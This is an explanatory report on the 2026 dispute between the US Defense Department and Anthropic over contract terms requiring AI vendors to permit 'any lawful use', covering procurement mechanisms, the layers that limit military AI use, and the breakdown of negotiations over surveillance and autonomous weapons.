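# The Pentagon's demand that AI vendors permit all lawful military uses

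## How the Pentagon buys AI and what limits its use

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, ordered that the Pentagon's contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use", meaning the military may use a model for anything the law allows, regardless of the developer's preferences. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed to drop most of its conditions but kept two. It would not permit mass domestic surveillance, meaning the bulk collection or analysis of data on people in the United States without individual suspicion. It also would not permit fully autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The government responded by cutting the company off from federal work and labelling it a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled against the government on most of Anthropic's claims.

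Officials argue that civilian and military authorities, who answer to the public, must decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic argues that a developer may withhold its product from uses it judges dangerous or beyond what the product can reliably do. How much either argument matters in practice depends on procurement details, such as who holds the contract and who can still access a model once it runs on a military network.

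### How a commercial model reaches the military

Only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense. He described the models of that time as "homebrew" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

The Pentagon took a large step towards commercial models on 14 July 2025, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced direct agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department could spend up to $200 million on each agreement but did not commit to spending that much. CDAO (2025) said the purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little direction from the user. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*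 that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and began modestly. According to the company's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, Anthropic was to help the department find and develop uses for Claude and eventually design a prototype service.

Most personnel encounter commercial AI through GenAI.mil, a portal where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use chatbots for office work and other tasks. The department launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the portal (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), but ChatGPT and xAI's Grok went live only on 31 August. Officials had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute derailed that, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*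 (2026).

Counts of the portal's users vary. In September 2026 Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. Within two days, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the portal had more than 2 million users in a single week. A weekly count cannot exceed a running total, so one of the figures is out of date or counts something different.

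The three chatbots on GenAI.mil are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest tier for sensitive but unclassified data on the Pentagon's cloud security scale. Information classified up to secret requires Level 6, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains, and Level 7 is above that. When Anthropic sued in March 2026, it cited press reports that Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) on the Pentagon's classified systems. In May, the War Department, the Pentagon's name for itself since September 2025, announced that eight other companies would deploy their technology at both classified levels "for lawful operational use". They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

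The Pentagon can also get a model through another contractor's product. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists these dates among the undisputed facts. One such platform is the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir supplies for military data. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) recounts a Washington Post report that Claude, running inside Maven, generated proposed targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

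When a model is embedded this way, the Pentagon contracts with the integrator, here Palantir, which may have a separate commercial agreement with the developer. Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, warns that rights and restrictions can be spread across these contracts, with different remedies in each. A developer's direct agreement with the government may therefore not determine how soldiers use its model in the field. To address this, Anthropic had the partners that served the Pentagon agree to its usage restrictions.

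### What an other transaction agreement changes

Federal agencies usually buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook that supplies standard clauses and procedures for handling disputes. An other transaction agreement is a federal agreement outside that rulebook. NASA pioneered these agreements after 1958, and Congress gave the Pentagon a version for research projects in 1989. They are meant to attract companies that would not accept ordinary government contracting. The Pentagon can also use them to buy prototypes. If it awarded a prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can move to production without holding another competition.

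The current administration favours other transactions. In March 2025 Hegseth made them the default for buying capabilities under the department's software acquisition process, and an executive order of April 2025 set a general preference for them. According to *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (Kwastel and Murphy, 2026), a paper for the research organisation MITRE, the statutes still require a research or prototype project. The paper proposes that Congress let the department use other transactions to buy finished commercial products as well.

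Tillipman identifies Anthropic's July 2025 agreement as a prototype other transaction. The form of the other three agreements is less certain, because CDAO called all four "contract awards", while Anthropic described the others as similar to its own.

The form of the agreement matters when the parties disagree. If a vendor concludes that the military is using its model in a way the agreement forbids, it generally has to keep working during the dispute under an ordinary defence contract. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* traces this duty to a disputes clause, required by defence procurement rules, that obliges the contractor to "proceed diligently" until the claim is finally resolved. The government can end the contract for its own convenience or direct changes to the work. A vendor with a good claim may not win until months or years after the contested use, and the remedy is usually money.

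An other transaction agreement includes none of this automatically. The Contract Disputes Act, the statute behind the ordinary process, does not apply, and no other statute supplies a substitute. The *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, tells Pentagon negotiators this and advises them to consider writing a dispute procedure into the agreement, with deadlines and an escalation process before anyone goes to court. The parties also negotiate who may end the agreement, on what grounds, with how much notice, and what either side then owes. Negotiators may also seek a right for the government to change terms without the vendor's consent, in which case the guide suggests settling in advance whether the vendor gets compensation.

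So a vendor with bargaining power could in principle negotiate a right to suspend service if the customer breaks a stated limit, which an ordinary contract would be unlikely to include, while a vendor with less power could end up with no agreed procedure for resolving disputes. If the department follows a prototype with an ordinary production contract, the Contract Disputes Act applies again.

Tillipman doubts that even a strong right to terminate would protect a vendor's limits. A vendor that terminates must withdraw its technology entirely, and by then the use it objected to has already happened. The vendor may also be unable to terminate. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

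### Four layers of limits

Law, internal department policy, contract terms and a model's behaviour can each stop the military from using the model in a particular way. The main difference between these limits is who can change them.

The Constitution and federal statutes bind the department regardless of what contracts it signs. The Fourth Amendment, for instance, forbids unreasonable searches, and it limits government surveillance of Americans whether a person or an AI model does the analysis. Amending the Constitution requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so these limits mostly change through new statutes or court decisions, over months or years. But how a law is applied can change faster than its text. Government lawyers decide what the law permits on the day of an operation, and Tillipman observes that the government is often the only interpreter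 at that moment.

The department sets its own internal policy. The main example in this dispute is Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapon systems. Officers and officials have to follow it, but the department's leaders can rewrite it without Congress as quickly as they can agree on a new text and sign it. Hegseth's order of 9 January 2026 is one indication of the pace an administration can set, as it allowed 180 days for the new language to enter contracts.

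Contract terms bind only the parties that signed them, and both must consent to any change unless they have agreed otherwise. They can agree on a change within days. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, and by 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted new wording on domestic surveillance in response to a public backlash. Enforcing a contractual limit requires someone to notice the breach. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but the district court found this to be "a purely contractual limit". The company could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the department used the model.

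Limits of this kind usually come from a vendor's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its model and which they accept as a condition of service. Anthropic's policy is unusually well documented because of the lawsuit. Its general version barred customers from using the model to design weapons, exploit cyber vulnerabilities or surveil people without their consent, which would have ruled out much ordinary military work. For government customers, Anthropic added an addendum that allowed some of this work, such as analyzing lawfully collected foreign intelligence. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's platform partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout. Google had set a broader limit in 2018, when its chief executive, Sundar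 Pichai, said in a statement quoted by Trope that the company was not developing AI for use in weapons but would keep working with the military in many other areas. Neither company refused military customers as such. The Pentagon did not at first treat Anthropic's restrictions as a security problem, and it granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting while they were in force.

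The last layer is the model itself. Its training may lead it to refuse a request, or a filter around it may block the request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, and says it did so promptly. Only the vendor can retrain its model, which requires releasing a new version. Filters are quicker to adjust, if the vendor still runs them.

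Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests than the civilian version. The district court describes only one monitoring safeguard on it, which records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, but the safeguard cannot block anything. The court also found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor into the model once the government has deployed it in a national security system. Any remaining refusals are those Anthropic trained into the model before delivery.

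OpenAI says its own agreement works differently. The model runs only in the cloud, and the company keeps control of the safety stack, meaning the classifiers, monitoring and access limits around the model. It can update those classifiers while the military is using the system. OpenAI can therefore stop a use as it happens, which Anthropic could not, but doing so could conflict with the contract. Tillipman asks which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks something that "any lawful use" permits. Hegseth's January order suggests the department's answer. In it, he tells officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman reads as covering technical blocks as well as contract terms.

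## The January 2026 order for "any lawful use" contracts

Hegseth's order on vendors' usage policies is one paragraph in a six-page memorandum of 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including one to develop AI agents for planning and managing battles and another to extend GenAI.mil to all classification levels. He also told the services to catalogue their data and make it available for AI. The paragraph on vendors is on the fifth page, under a heading that ends "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

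### What the order could reach

In that paragraph Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He named no official to carry this out and set no deadline for it, but he gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees buying, 180 days (until 8 July 2026) to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department obtains AI services. CDAO, the department's AI office, had 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a primary criterion for choosing what to buy. Hegseth also told CDAO to align all the department's existing AI guidance with the memorandum.

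The sentence about usage policy constraints has the widest reach because it concerns which models officials may choose. A vendor's published policy could count against its model even if the contract never mentioned that policy. If Tillipman is right that the sentence also covers technical blocks, a vendor could accept all the department's terms and still lose the work because its model refused a lawful task. Hegseth's reference to "models" free from constraints supports her reading, but not conclusively, because a usage policy is ordinarily a document and models sometimes refuse requests that no policy requires them to refuse.

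The contract language is narrower and easier to enforce. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a vendor could not claim a breach when the military used the model in a lawful way that the vendor disliked. But the clause would not oblige the vendor to make the model comply. That would take a further term, such as a duty to remove refusals on request.

The procurement structure also limits the clause's reach. Hegseth wrote "contract", but Anthropic's agreement was an "other transaction", so a clause added to the rules for ordinary contracts would not have applied to it automatically. When the department gets a model through an integrator such as Palantir, the clause binds the integrator, which then has to obtain matching terms from the developer. The department also could not simply rewrite its existing agreement with Anthropic. According to the University of Oxford's expert comment *Pentagon-Anthropic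 dispute reflects governance failures* (2026), the administration had accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it made the July 2025 award, and Anthropic would not give up the last two of them.

Benchmarks for objectivity would test the model's answers. Hegseth ruled out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with objectively truthful responses, but did not say how to measure this. A benchmark of truthfulness might miss refusals, because a refusal is not an untruthful answer. One critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called the 90-day deadline "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". Tillipman, in an interview with Kirkland (2026) in *Professor*, predicted that the undefined criterion would lead to bid protests, in which losing companies challenge a contract award.

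CDAO's review of existing guidance can change only the department's own documents, but those documents now matter more because they contain many of the limits that remain once a vendor's own restrictions are gone.

In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns of tension between the order and the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial products. It suggests that some vendors may need separate product lines for the military. Anthropic already had one, Claude Gov, but that did not prevent its dispute with the Pentagon.

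### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

The rest of the memorandum helps explain why Hegseth treated vendors' conditions as an obstacle. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, so it is hard to tell how much misbehaviour he was prepared to accept, or in which systems.

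He turned the preference for speed into a purchasing rule. CDAO must get vendors' latest models into use within 30 days of public release, and officials must make this a primary criterion when they buy. Tillipman told Kirkland that this was "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building frameworks for testing systems over their whole life. The deadline also complicates the order on usage policies, because a new version of a model may refuse different requests from the old one. The department can find this out only by testing each version, and it now has less time to do so.

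Hegseth lists testing among the possible "blockers", along with certification, contracting and authorizations to operate, the security approvals a system needs to run on a military network. He created a Barrier Removal Board to deal with them. It meets monthly under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and may waive any "non-statutory" requirement. The board cannot waive an act of Congress, but it can set aside internal department policy, which governs much of testing and fielding. Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, and so made no exception for it.

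Tillipman objects that the memorandum provides no controls to compensate for the board's waivers. If the board waives a test before deployment, for example, the memorandum does not require closer monitoring afterwards. This somewhat weakens the case for "any lawful use". Officials say that vendors' limits are unnecessary because the military has its own, but the memorandum makes many of the military's limits easier to waive.

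### The earlier meaning of responsible AI

The department had spent six years developing a different approach. In February 2020, during the first Trump administration, it adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" meant taking deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. "Governable" included being able to switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. A 2022 plan signed by Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, required officials to manage the risks from design through to use. It said that an ethics review before purchase or a final check before fielding would not be enough.

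None of this gave vendors a say in military operations. The principles bound the department, and a company that wanted its own limits had to negotiate them. The January order directed officials to stop accepting vendors' limits and separately redefined the standard that the department applied to itself.

Hegseth explained the new standard in a speech at SpaceX in Texas on 12 January. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he said, according to the official account, Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities", used securely and within the laws that govern the department. This definition omits reliability and the ability to shut a system down, so a system could meet it and still fail too often for the job.

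ARI, an advocacy group, objects mainly on grounds of reliability. It argues that buyers of AI must trade off speed, capability and reliability, and that the Pentagon has chosen speed and capability. Occasional errors that are a nuisance when a chatbot writes memos could kill people if a targeting system made them at the same rate.

The January strategy broke only partly with earlier policy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticises it for leaving out ethics, but finds much in common with the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which also pushed for rapid adoption of commercial models. The article adds that Hegseth did not rescind the department's stated preference for human control over the use of force. Commanders might therefore disagree about how much human control the policy still requires.

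The Barrier Removal Board also cannot waive section 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires a cross-department team to develop frameworks covering, among other things, compliance with ethical principles when the department develops and buys AI models. In *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a law-firm analysis, Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026) think the department may comply in a way that favours speed and fewer constraints on use.

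### The case for the order and the objections

Hegseth gave the simplest reason in his Texas speech: "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Commanders who plan an operation around a model need to know that it will work when the operation begins. A vendor that could object halfway through would put the people involved at risk, however good its reasons.

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that the rules and policies of the US military cannot be in one company's hands. Voters choose the president and Congress oversees the department, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. In a small example of that oversight, Senator Jacky Rosen questioned Hegseth about AI at a public hearing on 30 April 2026. He replied, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the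 Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). His answer put an assurance on the record but gave senators no way to check it.

Tillipman wants Congress and the courts, rather than vendors, to decide questions about surveillance and lethal force. She objects to what she calls "regulation by contract", in which the government settles these questions in negotiations with one company at a time, without the public deliberation that goes into a statute. Her objection applies to Hegseth's clause and also to Anthropic's red lines as a long-term solution.

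She also thinks the standard clause will change how officials bargain. She told Kirkland that once "any lawful use" is the starting point, the government has to justify adding oversight, which affects its rights to audit a system, obtain data and require tests. The clause widens what the government may do with a model and takes away none of its rights to inspect one, so it would not have this effect alone. Her concern is more convincing in light of the rest of the memorandum, because a contracting officer who asks for another month of testing has to defend the delay to superiors who track speed and can call testing a blocker.

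The order is also in tension with the administration's own purchasing policy, which favours commercial products. Federal agencies most commonly buy AI as ordinary commercial software and accept commercial terms, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Those terms normally include a usage policy. By striking it out, the department asks for something the vendor does not sell to other customers. The department may be entitled to do so, but it gives up some of the simplicity of buying off the shelf, and the vendor may raise its price or decline.

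### From the order to the agreements

In early February Lee and colleagues described the standard clause as "not yet publicly released". By early March OpenAI had disclosed some wording from its Pentagon agreement, which Tillipman describes as framed around "any lawful use". The Department of War's 1 May announcement about the eight companies, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, instead uses the phrase "lawful operational use". Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the announcement first named seven companies and that the department added Oracle later that day. Oracle (2026) wrote "for lawful use" in its own press release.

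The two phrases from May resemble Hegseth's but don't match it exactly. "Operational" could limit the permission to military operations, or a press officer could have added a word that appears nowhere in the agreements. Amazon Web Services and Oracle are mainly cloud providers, so their consent to lawful use would not by itself settle the terms for another developer's model running on their servers. Toh and Mullins rightly say only that the Pentagon's new deals "appear to" give it more control over how it uses the models.

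The May agreements also strengthened the department's position by giving it several suppliers on its classified networks, so it loses less if one refuses a task or withdraws. Michael said that day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Having alternatives reduces a vendor's leverage more than a contract clause can, if the alternatives are good enough and units can switch between them. Switching has been difficult, and in October Toh and Mullins cited media reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

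On 5 June President Trump went further than Hegseth, whose clause takes away a vendor's right to object, by issuing an instruction aimed at its ability to interfere. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security work to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or prevent its use. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not contain the words "any lawful use". A company that had dropped its usage policy but could still cut off access from its own servers would comply with Hegseth's clause but not with Trump's instruction.

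Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for important missions. Tillipman saw that the government wanted to drop contractors more easily, but the memorandum did not include contract language. "I'm waiting to see what that looks like in a clause," she said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

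Trump's memorandum is more cautious about testing than Hegseth's. It requires "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing and evaluation, and a Pentagon board could not ordinarily waive a president's instruction. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, also saw no dramatic break but warned that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

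### The missing clause and the October guidance

Hegseth's deadline for the standard clause passed on 8 July 2026, but no public text of the clause was known by early December. The department may have circulated one internally, or it may have negotiated similar terms separately in each agreement, as the differing phrases in May would suggest. To add a clause to all ordinary defence contracts, it would usually invite comments and then amend its published procurement regulations. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, released its own AI contract terms on 1 October after taking public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

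Without a text, outsiders cannot tell how far the Pentagon's standard goes. It might only stop a vendor from enforcing its usage policy, or it might also require the vendor to remove refusals from the model. "Lawful" might require compliance with department policies such as Directive 3000.09, or only with statutes and the Constitution. A company that wants to sell to the Pentagon has to find out in negotiations.

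The department did publish contract language in October, but it covered the other half of Hegseth's paragraph. On 20 October John Tenaglia, its head of contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders guidance on buying "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral models. He was carrying out Trump's July 2025 executive order, which requires language models bought by federal agencies to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. It also forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

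Tenaglia supplied three templates, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The office that needs a model uses the first to choose what the vendor must disclose about it. The second provides wording for solicitations that tells bidders what documents to submit, and the third provides contract language. Compliance with the White House principles is mandatory, but buyers may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. The guidance also makes allowances for resellers, since they usually know less about a model than its developer does.

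Harper's account doesn't mention "any lawful use" language or describe the objectivity benchmarks that Hegseth wanted within 90 days. A benchmark would compare all models' scores on the same questions, while Tenaglia's templates require vendors to supply documents that officials use to judge compliance. The templates are easier to administer, but they depend more on what the vendor chooses to reveal.

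The guidance came late in the government's schedule, since the White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) had given agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It also told them to amend existing language-model contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. But Mondaq's *In bid to ban woke AI, White House imposes transparency requirements* points out that the White House requirements have an exception for national security systems that the Pentagon manages. Under these rules, vendors may therefore have to document the neutrality of a chatbot that drafts office memos but not that of a model on a classified network.

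## The failed negotiation with Anthropic

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" months before Hegseth made that standard an order. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, officials told the company that it must first drop all its usage restrictions for the department and the department's contractors and subcontractors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed this among the undisputed facts. Anthropic alleged in its complaint that officials extended the demand later that year to every existing and future deployment of Claude. The broader demand threatened Anthropic's work on classified systems as well as its chance to gain new users through GenAI.mil.

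### Three months of drafts

Anthropic's existing terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions but kept its two red lines. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over the red lines by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, and they exchanged draft contract language.

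Amodei based most of his argument on what he knew about Claude. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave" and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and, when used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another vendor.

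Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A more reliable model might one day remove the technical objection to autonomous weapons, but not an objection based on the company's values. Officials therefore had some grounds for treating the limits as a policy and not just a product warning.

Michael's side of the correspondence became public in the summer, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes from it. After weeks of silence in January, Michael wrote that he hoped for Amodei's "revised POV". Amodei repeated his red lines, and Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also refused to distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons.

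That refusal may go back to a conversation in early December. Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged him, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). In a court declaration that seems to describe the same exchange, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. The two sides gave "starkly different accounts" of the discussion, according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By late February Anthropic was saying publicly that the military could use Claude for missile defence.

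### The Venezuela report

In mid-February Axios reported that the US military had used Claude in the operation in Venezuela that captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's complaint cites a Fox News headline of 16 February that linked questions about the "Maduro raid" to a Pentagon review of the company as a possible supply-chain risk.

The court record probably describes the same episode, though the judge did not name the operation. Michael said that, in a conversation with a software vendor that supports military operations, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude. The record does not show whether the executive's concern was Claude's ability to do the task or the legality or morality of the use. Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use, and before the government acted against the company, Amodei had told the department that he had no objection.

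The episode did not breach either red line. Michael wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use, but he was alarmed that a supplier had asked about an operation at all. The question might have been the start of an objection, or it might have been what a careful vendor asks when customers use its product in a new setting. It is hard to tell which without the executive's words.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

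Officials were threatening Anthropic in the press before Hegseth met Amodei. One told Axios in mid-February that the department would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand". Another said the talks were continuing because "we need them and we need them now".

The meeting took place on 24 February. The court relied on a description of it by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses.

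Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence needs, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory", because one implied that the company was a danger and the other that its product was essential. The two ideas are not strictly incompatible, since a buyer can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but the department would remove Claude from its systems in one case and insist on keeping it in the other.

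Overnight on 25–26 February, the department sent new wording that officials called their final offer. Anthropic replied that the wording made "virtually no progress" on either red line (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable*). The company also complained of "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). Amodei wrote to Michael that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

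Amodei refused publicly that day. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he presented Anthropic as a willing defence supplier. The military was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and he wanted that to continue. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He called partially autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical". He objected that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that proper guardrails did not exist. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department had not accepted.

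Amodei's objection to surveillance applied even if Claude made no mistakes. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and he warned that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that current law might allow some of this, so a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" on which it made operational decisions. He also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). In a post quoted by Michigan Public (2026), he wrote that if Anthropic did not agree by 5:01 p.m. on Friday, the department would end the partnership and "deem them a supply chain risk". Michael had already told reporters that it was "not democratic"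 for the company to limit military use of Claude.

The table sets out the positions in the negotiators' own phrases.

| Issue | The department | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "every LAWFUL purpose" (Hegseth) | "our two requested safeguards in place" (Amodei) |
| Authority over operations | no "veto power" for a vendor (Hegseth) | "the Department of War, not private companies" (Amodei) |
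| Autonomous weapons | "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons (Michael) | "simply not reliable enough" (Amodei) |
| Mass domestic surveillance | "no interest" (Parnell) | "the law has not yet caught up" (Amodei) |

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 74 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The dispute over whether the law allowed him to do this went to the courts.

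Michael was still on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted, a source told Axios (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026).

### Why they could not agree

Given their stated positions, the two sides should have been able to reach a deal. The department denied planning to use Claude for either purpose, as The Washington Times (2026) also reported, and Anthropic had accepted nearly everything else. If the department did not want the two uses, it would seem to give up little by promising to avoid them.

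Reports of Michael's last offer cast doubt on that premise. Axios's source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their locations, web browsing and financial information bought from data brokers. Parameter, citing a Financial Times report, similarly says the talks collapsed when officials asked Anthropic to delete wording about analyzing bulk data. These accounts rely on unnamed sources and could share an origin. If they are right, the parties disagreed about a use that the department did want to keep available.

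Parnell's denial could still have been sincere, since an official might take "mass surveillance" to mean unlawful spying and not count lawful purchases from data brokers. For Amodei, such purchases were the main example of what he wanted to prevent. Both men could therefore reject "mass surveillance" and still disagree about whether Claude may search millions of Americans' phone locations. The gap on autonomous weapons looks smaller, because Amodei objected to using current models in them but did not rule them out permanently.

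Precedent also mattered to the department. Hegseth had ordered the same clause into every AI contract, and an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other vendors to ask for their own. But this cannot have ruled out an exception entirely. The department had worked under the two limits for about two years, and on 4 March, five days after the break, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." If the department had insisted on its standard clause unchanged, there would have been little to draft, though Anthropic may have given ground by then. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people at the company or advising Amodei believed they had been "within inches" of a deal that would have satisfied both sides.

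It was harder to settle who would interpret the limits. Michael's account of the December meeting suggests he feared that a commander would have to telephone a company during an attack. He later wrote that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The district court found no evidence that the company had sought anything beyond the usage limits. Michael explained that he had based the claim on Anthropic's December comments about exceptions. Anthropic apparently offered exceptions to make its limits more flexible, and Michael took the offer as a requirement to ask permission.

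His fear was somewhat abstract, because Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off. In an emergency, a commander could have broken the contract and left the legal dispute for later. Still, a military can reasonably want contracts that its officers can obey in an emergency. Anthropic had a similar problem with the department's overnight draft. If the department alone decides when a safeguard applies, the vendor gains little from having it in the contract.

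It is difficult to judge how far distrust caused the failure. In a memorandum of 2 March justifying the designation, Michael called Anthropic "a hostile party" that might disable or alter Claude during a war. The court found that nothing in the record described Anthropic as untrustworthy until after the dispute became public, and it described the private emails as respectful. Albergotti dates Michael's anger to December, but his article appeared on the day of the ultimatum, when people close to the talks had reasons to influence public opinion.

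The department's dependence on Claude probably made any distrust worse. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael recalls the moment when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was and what losing access would mean. In February, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified networks. If there had been several, the department could have given the disputed work to another vendor and kept Claude for the rest.

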